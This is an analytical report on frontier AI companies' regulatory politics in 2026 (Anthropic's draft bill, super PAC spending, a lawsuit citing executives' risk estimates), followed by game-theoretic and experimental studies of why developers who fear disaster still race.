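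Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of the June ideas, not a full list of what Anthropic wanted, and said its thresholds for harm came from California law. He argued that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse and that courts could act quickly, as they do in workplace safety emergencies. He also said the company would revise the language on state laws. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a workplace safety official can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the legal argument happens after the danger has stopped. He also notes that an incident like the Hugging Face attack wouldn't reach the draft's thresholds.

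Anthropic had a reason to fear the executive branch. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi, thinks it might make sense to limit powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

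Fear of an abusive president explains why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but not why the company wanted to stop California and New York from requiring more disclosure, or why the draft had no licensing for auditors. As Bullock says, unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

In November Amodei reversed the position on state law. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits. These principles are much closer to what his warnings imply. But Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed. If he is right, a company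 can support strict principles without much fear of having to follow them soon. The next text Anthropic sends to Congress will show which position it supports.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's leaders sound more willing to accept regulation than its record suggests. Shane Legg has said that AI "can and should be regulated", and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Yet Google criticised SB 1047, and it has since been much less visible than Anthropic or OpenAI in fights over particular bills. It has also stayed out of the new AI election groups. Its parent company, Alphabet, gives money to both parties through an ordinary corporate fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

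Meta has been consistent, though it may be mistaken. Zuckerberg doesn't think the danger calls for new rules, and Meta has opposed rules such as SB 1047.

Musk called for oversight of AI as early as 2014, and in August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have covered xAI. Of the chief executives who took a position on the bill, he probably risked the most, because his company was trying to catch up. But he has since spent heavily on Republicans, and their president has dismissed calls for AI regulation.

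### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the groups were super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would replace state laws, while Public First wanted stricter oversight.

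The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and thezvi.

| Group or donor | Link to a developer | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million; the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, are also major donors | Spent at least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won |
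| Public First | Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that its non-profit arm raised | Spent over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| Meta's political groups | Meta | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | Aimed at state races |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Over $445 million | Not an AI campaign; he spent about half in Texas, where most statewide Republican candidates lost |

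The share of candidates who won is a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to find that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races in the general election, by which time voters had turned against the industry.

The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and lost his race for Congress. NDTV Profit, whose total is slightly higher, reported that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him.

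Of all the spending, the money spent for and against Bores comes closest to a vote on a specific bill, the RAISE Act, which he wrote. Amodei says Anthropic supported the act, and the company gave money to the side that defended Bores. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against him.

OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, and Brockman gave his own money. But according to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the group. Other candidates could also see what had happened to a legislator who regulated AI. After the race, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI employees.

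Anthropic's donations also warrant some scepticism. According to Sledge, the company told the non-profit that received them not to spend them on elections. That condition has limited effect, because money for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for advertisements.

### Why a sincere company might oppose a bill

A company that fears AI can still have good reasons to oppose a particular law, such as poor drafting. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality", according to AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*. Fifty states could also write fifty sets of rules, and reconciling them would take time that a developer's safety staff could put to better use.

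Weak enforcement is a less obvious reason. Suppose a law requires every developer to test for dangerous abilities, but no one checks the results. A careful company would spend months on the tests while a careless rival filled in a form, so the law would make it harder for the careful company to compete without making anyone else safer. thezvi has this worry about Amodei's risk assessments, which he thinks xAI or Meta could game if they chose to.

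### Why a selfish company might support one

Critics usually say that strict rules protect the companies that can afford to comply. This is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected this accusation.

The mechanism depends on costs that don't grow with a company's size. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million, enough to drive the smaller company out of the market.

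The actual bills mostly avoid this. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies covered. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 has the same $500 million threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A start-up would pay nothing under these rules, while a company just over the threshold would pay about 4% of its revenue in the example above. That could discourage companies near the threshold from growing, but it wouldn't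 protect Anthropic from competition with Google.

Regulatory capture is a bigger worry when the rules are secret. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. They argued that showing it only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

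The large developers also have more to gain from the part of the federal bills that removes state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have required audits by licensed auditors every six months and set fines of up to $1 million a day, but it would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. For a developer facing strict laws in California, New York and Illinois, a mild federal law that cancels them can be better than no federal law. So a company's support for "federal regulation" means little unless the company also says what should happen to state laws.

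### Telling the two apart

A company that sincerely objects to how a bill is drafted should be able to say which changes would win its support, and then support the bill once legislators adopt them. Anthropic did most of this with SB 1047. OpenAI named an alternative in Massachusetts. A company that raises new objections each time legislators address the old ones probably doesn't want any law.

A company's objection should also stay consistent from one legislature to another. If it tells California to leave the matter to Congress, it should ask Congress for a law at least as strong. OpenAI did poorly by this standard in 2025, and so did Anthropic with its October draft.

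Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would apply to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so it would slow the leading developer. Anthropic was speeding up sharply with the help of its own models, by METR's measurements, and the rule would set it back a great deal. A company looking for protection from rivals wouldn't choose such a rule. By contrast, the October draft's limits on state law would mainly have benefited the companies that those laws regulate, including Anthropic.

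By these tests, Anthropic's record is mixed and OpenAI's is worse, since OpenAI has alternated between publicly calling for rules and opposing them. Public spirit alone doesn't explain either company's record, but self-interest alone is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's, because it backed SB 53 when few in the industry did. Anthropic seems to want strong rules in principle while trying to keep control over how they apply to itself.

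### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (xAI) in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They say the companies endanger public health, interfere with other people's computer systems and go against the state's policy of developing AI safely. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* also reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms, which should help them show they have a right to sue.

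Their evidence includes break-ins by AI agents, but much of it comes from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's 2023 remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". They also cite a securities filing, dated two days before the suit, in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

State governments have asked for similar orders. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. OpenAI replied to Florida that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

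The November suit partly meets that objection, because an injunction would bind five leading American developers at once. It would do what the companies say they can't do alone, without an agreement that might break antitrust law. It would not bind DeepSeek or other foreign developers, however. The companies can't easily deny that the danger is real, but they can reasonably argue that a court is the wrong place to decide how fast a whole industry should move.

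This gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less, because a company that knew about a danger looks worse in court than one that didn't. If a 25% estimate is used as evidence, the next chief executive may decline to give a number.

So far there is little sign that the suit has made the companies stop warning. Amodei published his principles 18 days after the suit and called fully automated self-improvement "dangerous". Silence wouldn't have kept the companies out of court, since the plaintiffs also sued Meta, whose leaders warn least. Securities law and SB 53 also require some disclosure, whatever the lawyers advise.

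The public is more likely to lose what companies and their staff say voluntarily, such as detailed risk reports or posts like Hubinger's. It has learned more from these than from the chief executives' percentages, and companies can easily stop them without breaking any law.

Courts could limit the damage by asking what a company did after it recognised a danger, so that the admission alone would prove nothing. Amodei's position that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care is consistent with this approach. American evidence law already has a similar rule for repairs. If a company fixes a dangerous staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might leave the staircase broken.

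## How can a race make developers who fear disaster cut safety?

A company that wants strict laws still has to decide what to do until they pass, while its rivals keep building AI. Economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain how companies that fear a disaster could still make one more likely. Their models also help show when promises and inspections could get companies out of this situation.

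### Slow down or race?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, describes two companies that each choose either to slow down or to race towards superintelligence. The scores are illustrative. If both slow down, nothing changes and each scores 0. A company that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 10, and its rival scores −10. If the winner loses control, both score −90. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

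Suppose the winner has a 5% chance of losing control. If A races alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. If the chance is 20%, A's expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. The table gives A's expected score in every case.

| | 5% danger | 20% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B slows down | 5 | −10 |
| A slows down, B races | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |

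At 5%, A does better by racing whether B slows down (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). The same is true for B, so both race and score −4.5, when both could have scored 0 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, A still does better by racing if B races, but it does better by slowing down if B slows down. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each company will slow down if it is sure the other will.

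The game changes at the probability of disaster where racing alone has an expected value of zero. With these scores, that threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. It would be 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two were equally large. So two leaders who agree about the odds of disaster may be playing different games because they value the outcomes differently. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who hopes superintelligence will save them from dying of old age has more to gain from winning, which raises the threshold.

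The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 5 by breaking a joint promise to slow down. Inspectors could expose the cheating, but removing the incentive would take a fine, a law or some other penalty worth more than 5. In the assurance game, nobody gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. Each company races only because it fears the other will, so inspectors who can show each that the other has slowed down may be enough.

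A doesn't have to be certain that B will slow down. At 20% danger, A should slow down if it thinks the probability that B will is above (0.8 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 90), or 44%. At 12% danger, the probability has to be above 81%. The more dangerous the companies think AI is, the less confident each has to be that the other will slow down.

It is hard to tell from what leaders say which game they think they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better. Those answers fit an assurance game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies still prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A more revealing question would be whether they would keep their own companies paused if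 they could cheat without being caught.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five conditions that help developers cooperate, and each fits the table:

- **High trust:** A thinks B is likely to slow down.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if neither is.
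- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a company that is careless alone gains little.

Small changes in these conditions can matter a lot. If A lost 20 points instead of 26 by slowing down alone at 20% danger, it would need to be only 17% sure that B would slow down too, rather than 44%. Askell and her co-authors also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that developers' interests conflict more than they do.

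### How careful can the leader afford to be?

Companies can also cut safety by degrees. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known model of how much they would cut.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success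 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by some gap. The paper states the leader's safety level with only a brief reason, but the steps are short:

1. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − gap.
2. If it does, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − gap. That is also what overtaking is worth to it, because it values success at 1.
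3. If it stays second, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* − gap is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* is greater than gap ÷ *e*.

The leader can raise its safety level, *s*, to gap ÷ *e* without tempting the second team to overtake, and *s* can't go above 1. So *s* = min(1, gap ÷ *e*), which is the paper's result.

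With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win with safety just under 0.2, which is worth almost 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would overtake with safety just under 0.4, because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing only 0.3. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

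| Leader's safety level | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gap of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both teams in this model know about the danger and care about it. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader still accepts a 60% chance of a disaster that it considers the worst possible outcome. The second team has already cut its safety to 0.2, so if the leader alone became more careful, it would lose to a team with an 80% chance of disaster. The leader could therefore truthfully call itself the more responsible competitor. If an agreement bound both teams to complete safety, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

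The model gives weaker support than it seems to for the usual argument against holding back alone, which is that someone more reckless would win. If the leader could publicly commit to complete safety before anyone else chose, the second team would need to cut its safety only to just below 0.8 to win. It would have no reason to go further, so the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20%. The leader would lose the race but expect 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, exactly what it gets by competing. This works only if no third team is close behind. Otherwise, the second and third teams would race each other, which is closer to the situation of today's companies.

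Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity, when skill can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by skipping precautions.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
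| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race always makes it more dangerous if the teams know either everyone's capability or no one's, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters enough in deciding who wins, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

A race is safest when developers know nothing about each other's progress. A leader that knows a rival is close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead, while a leader without that information has less reason to. This seems to weaken the case for putting outside evaluators inside every company, since they would tell each company more about the others.

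### When companies can watch each other

That conclusion depends on the teams choosing their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The firms care only about profit. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

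If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they can keep to a safe pace, and endless racing is no longer stable. In between, either pattern can last. In one of the paper's examples of this middle range, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.40 (in units of their starting profit) if both kept to a safe pace and 0.345 if both raced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too. So an executive can be right both that slowing down alone would be a mistake and that everyone would be better off if all the firms slowed down.

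Firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if anyone breaks it, but this works only if they notice cheating in time. A firm can hide a model internally for months before releasing it and build a lasting lead during that lag. In the middle range, a safe pace survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

In the 2013 model, information makes the race more dangerous because teams learn how much safety they have to give up, and nobody can respond afterwards. Information makes the race safer in the newer model because it lets a firm respond, which makes cheating less rewarding. The newer model fits today's companies better, since they release AI models every few weeks and can change their plans. It would fit less well in a final sprint towards one decisive system, when nobody would have time to react.

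Firms that can watch their rivals may still race to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival noticed. If it is short, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival isn't a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, both always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and shortening the delay can at first make an early stop harder to sustain.

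*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, as A and B do in the bottom row of the 20% column.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three competing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule held all three to the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

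The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts. Gan adjusted the strength of competition in his model until companies chose to race that fast, so the model estimates how much competition such a race would take rather than predicting the race. Each month of delay would reduce the model's measure of accumulated danger by 8.3 points. A company that only wanted its profits sooner, and ignored the danger to its rivals, would refuse a month's delay only if the delay reduced that measure by less than about 0.75 points. In the model, the desire to beat rivals has to explain why companies refuse a delay that would reduce it by 8.3. If a full-speed race carries a chance of catastrophe below about 12%, no amount of competition in the model explains racing that fast.

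He finds that requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the 75% only to about 54% if they kept racing. He concludes that the White House accord's audits will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

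### What people do in a race game

These models assume that companies are good at calculating their best strategy. The Anh Han and his colleagues instead use evolutionary models, in which companies copy whichever strategy has been succeeding. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster. An unsafe developer can ruin itself but not everyone else, so the model fits a product scandal better than human extinction.

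There is little experimental evidence on races like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) names a 2002 patent-race experiment as its nearest precedent. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

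At the 90% level, two players who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7 units, while two who always chose Safe would each expect 59. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of each player's appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. A later analysis found that the best predictor was the opponent's choice in the previous round. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just chosen it.

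The finding in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analyses, being ahead made people more careful only after a round in which both had chosen Safe. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

The study gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. It is much weaker evidence about companies that fear extinction, because the setback hurt only the winner and a player's bonus could not exceed £5. People also responded far less to danger than theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when successful strategies spread strongly, the evolutionary model predicts Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of danger. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the real choices more closely by adding a lot of random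 behaviour to the model.

Pham and colleagues also had seven AI models play the game. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. These figures are poor evidence of how anyone would behave in a real race. When the researchers tested a different, small model on the game, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the current state of play only 37% of the time.

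### Do the assumptions fit today's companies?

In the 2013 model, the first developer to finish wins everything. So far the real race has not worked that way, because several companies sell similar AI models and have stayed within months of each other. If losing is less bad for developers, enmity is lower and the leader can take more safety precautions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this possibility with two countries. The winner gets 1, the loser keeps a share of the prize, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, a disaster leaves both with nothing, and racing guarantees victory over a rival that pauses. If the loser keeps nothing, each country expects 0.5 from a joint pause and 0.85 from racing alone, so it races. If the loser keeps 80%, each expects 0.9 from a joint pause and still 0.85 from racing alone. Above a loser's share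 of 70%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each country does better by pausing if the other does too.

Leaders who expect recursive self-improvement may doubt that a loser would keep anything like 70%, since a small lead could become permanent. Their behaviour depends on what they expect, even if today's market looks nothing like a winner-takes-all contest.

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the second-place company's AI could cause one too. In the 20% column of the first table, suppose that each racing company has an independent 20% chance of losing control. If both race, the chance that neither loses control is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the chance of disaster is 36%. A's expected score from racing against B drops from −18 to −32.4, below the −26 it gets by slowing down alone. A should now slow down whatever B does, and the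 same is true whenever each company's chance of losing control is above about 11%.

However, this assumes that the companies' failures are unrelated. If they use the same methods with the same flaws, a second developer adds little danger, and the original table is closer to the truth. Anyone who says that a rival would build it anyway is therefore assuming that one more developer makes little difference to the danger. Two equally frightened people who disagree about that could reach opposite conclusions.

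Companies can test each other's public models but can't see the unreleased ones, so a leader may underestimate its lead and cut safety further than it needs to. In the 2013 model with enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4. This raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, and the leader gains nothing because it would have won anyway. The "excessive paranoia" about rivals that Jacob Coxon described at Anthropic could lead to this kind of mistake.

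The assumption that developers share an estimate of the danger fails most clearly. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, rejects a coordinated slowdown that Amodei thinks is necessary. In the first table, suppose A thinks the danger is 20% and B thinks it is 5%. B races whatever A does. A would slow down if B did, but it can see that B will race, so it races too, because by its own estimate racing gives it −18 and slowing down alone gives it −26. So the least worried company sets the pace. Inspectors can't fix this, because they would only confirm that B is racing.

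Evaluators could therefore help companies that already fear a disaster enough to want a joint slowdown. A company that doesn't would need a law or a penalty to make it slow down, unless evidence changed its mind. If published test results convinced B that the danger was 15%, B would be in an assurance game too, and would slow down if it were at least 63% sure that A would. Publishing alarming findings is therefore more useful than redacting them, as long as they don't also help rivals go faster.

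## What keeps leaders in the race, and do their reasons hold up?

Game theory can show how racing companies are likely to behave, but it takes the race as given. The people who run these companies chose to enter it, and some of them say they did so because they were afraid. Amodei has defended that choice in great detail. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice. He thinks the odds of disaster depend on who builds it and how, so a careful company can improve them by taking part.

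### "Someone else will build it anyway"

If several companies can build powerful AI, one company's withdrawal doesn't prevent it and leaves the work to people who may be less careful. This is a good argument for staying in the race if the careful company is likely enough to finish first and doesn't speed everyone up too much. An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on both conditions.

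Suppose that only the first AI to succeed matters, and that there is a 30% chance of disaster if the existing companies race by themselves. A careful newcomer has a one in four chance of finishing first, and a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If nothing else changed, its entry would lower the total risk by 3.75 points, to 26.25%. But a strong newcomer also makes its rivals hurry, and it has to hurry too. If the hurry adds 3 points to every company's risk, the total is 29.25%, slightly lower than without the newcomer. If it adds 5 points, the total is 31.25%, and the newcomer has made the world less safe.

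| What we assume about the newcomer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| It stays out | 30% |
| It enters, and the hurry adds 3 points | 29.25% |
| It enters, and the hurry adds 5 points | 31.25% |
| The hurry adds 5 points, but its example cuts its rivals' risk by 4 | 28.25% |
| As in the row above, but its own risk is really 25%, not 15% | 30.75% |
| The hurry adds nothing, but any company's AI can cause a disaster, not only the winner's | 40.5% |

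The 40.5% assumes that the newcomer and its rivals fail independently, so the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.85 × 0.70. In that case, a careful newcomer adds to the danger even if it doesn't change its rivals' pace. To lower the overall risk, it would have to cut its rivals' risk from 30% to below about 18%. Amodei answers that AI from careful developers is among the best defences against AI from careless ones. If he's right, a cut that large is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens.

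People who say that someone else would build it anyway assume that one company's hurry doesn't speed up AI development, because another start-up would have hired the same researchers and raised the same money. Amodei doesn't go that far, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Price cuts are one sign of how hard the companies push each other. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, two months after a much larger cut by OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

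The newcomer may also overestimate how much more careful it is than its rivals. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and Joe Benton attributed the company's record partly to luck. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe.

Anthropic is also paying one of its rivals. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave SpaceXAI an F for safety. The deal may slow SpaceXAI down at first, because it can't train its own models on the chips Anthropic is renting, but it can use the money to buy more chips later.

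Staying in the race is easier to justify than joining it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep everything they have learned from it and could hire its staff, so the race might not slow much. But this argument doesn't show that Anthropic has to try to lead, since it could stay in business without doing so.

### Pulling rivals up

Amodei's case for leading is the "race to the top," in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on others to follow. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and that this influence is stronger when the company setting the example is ahead.

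If he is right, rivals should have copied Anthropic's practices, including the expensive ones.

| What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (2023) | OpenAI did so three months later, and 12 companies had one by November 2025 |
| Promised outside evaluators employee-like access (September 2026) | Altman promised the same within hours, but OpenAI's November agreements gave less access |
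| Put strict filters on biology questions (2025) | Some competitors advertise that their models are more permissive |
| Stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies (September 2025) | Amodei knew of no other frontier developer that had followed by October 2026 |
| Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready (2023) | OpenAI also promised to halt in some cases, but Anthropic dropped its own promise in 2026 |
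| Allowed itself weaker safeguards if a rival was reckless (October 2024) | OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 |

The practices that spread mostly required little sacrifice. The facts about the biology filters and Chinese customers come from Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprints, and Amodei offers both as examples of what Anthropic has given up. The race to the top has limits, since rivals used the filters as a selling point against Anthropic. The exception for reckless rivals suggests that looser rules can also spread.

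Anthropic isn't solely responsible for the spread of safety frameworks. Governments pressed companies at the Seoul summit to publish them, and OpenAI may have planned its own before it saw Anthropic's.

A company also probably doesn't need to be in the lead to have this effect. The practice that spread furthest is Anthropic's framework, which it published in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the strongest model on the market. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better, and in a footnote to his November essay he wrote that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So a company could fall slightly behind, lose some influence and put less pressure on everyone else to hurry. Anthropic has never published an estimate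 of that tradeoff.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead because whoever leads in AI will shape its rules and norms. An authoritarian government with the best AI could watch and control its people far more closely than any government can now. Amodei adds that a lead lets democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength.

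How much American companies would lose by slowing down depends on how far ahead of China they are. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. According to Yeni Şafak, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Epoch's figure isn't an estimate of the gap between the two countries. It also covers only models that people can use, so it leaves out any that American companies are holding back.

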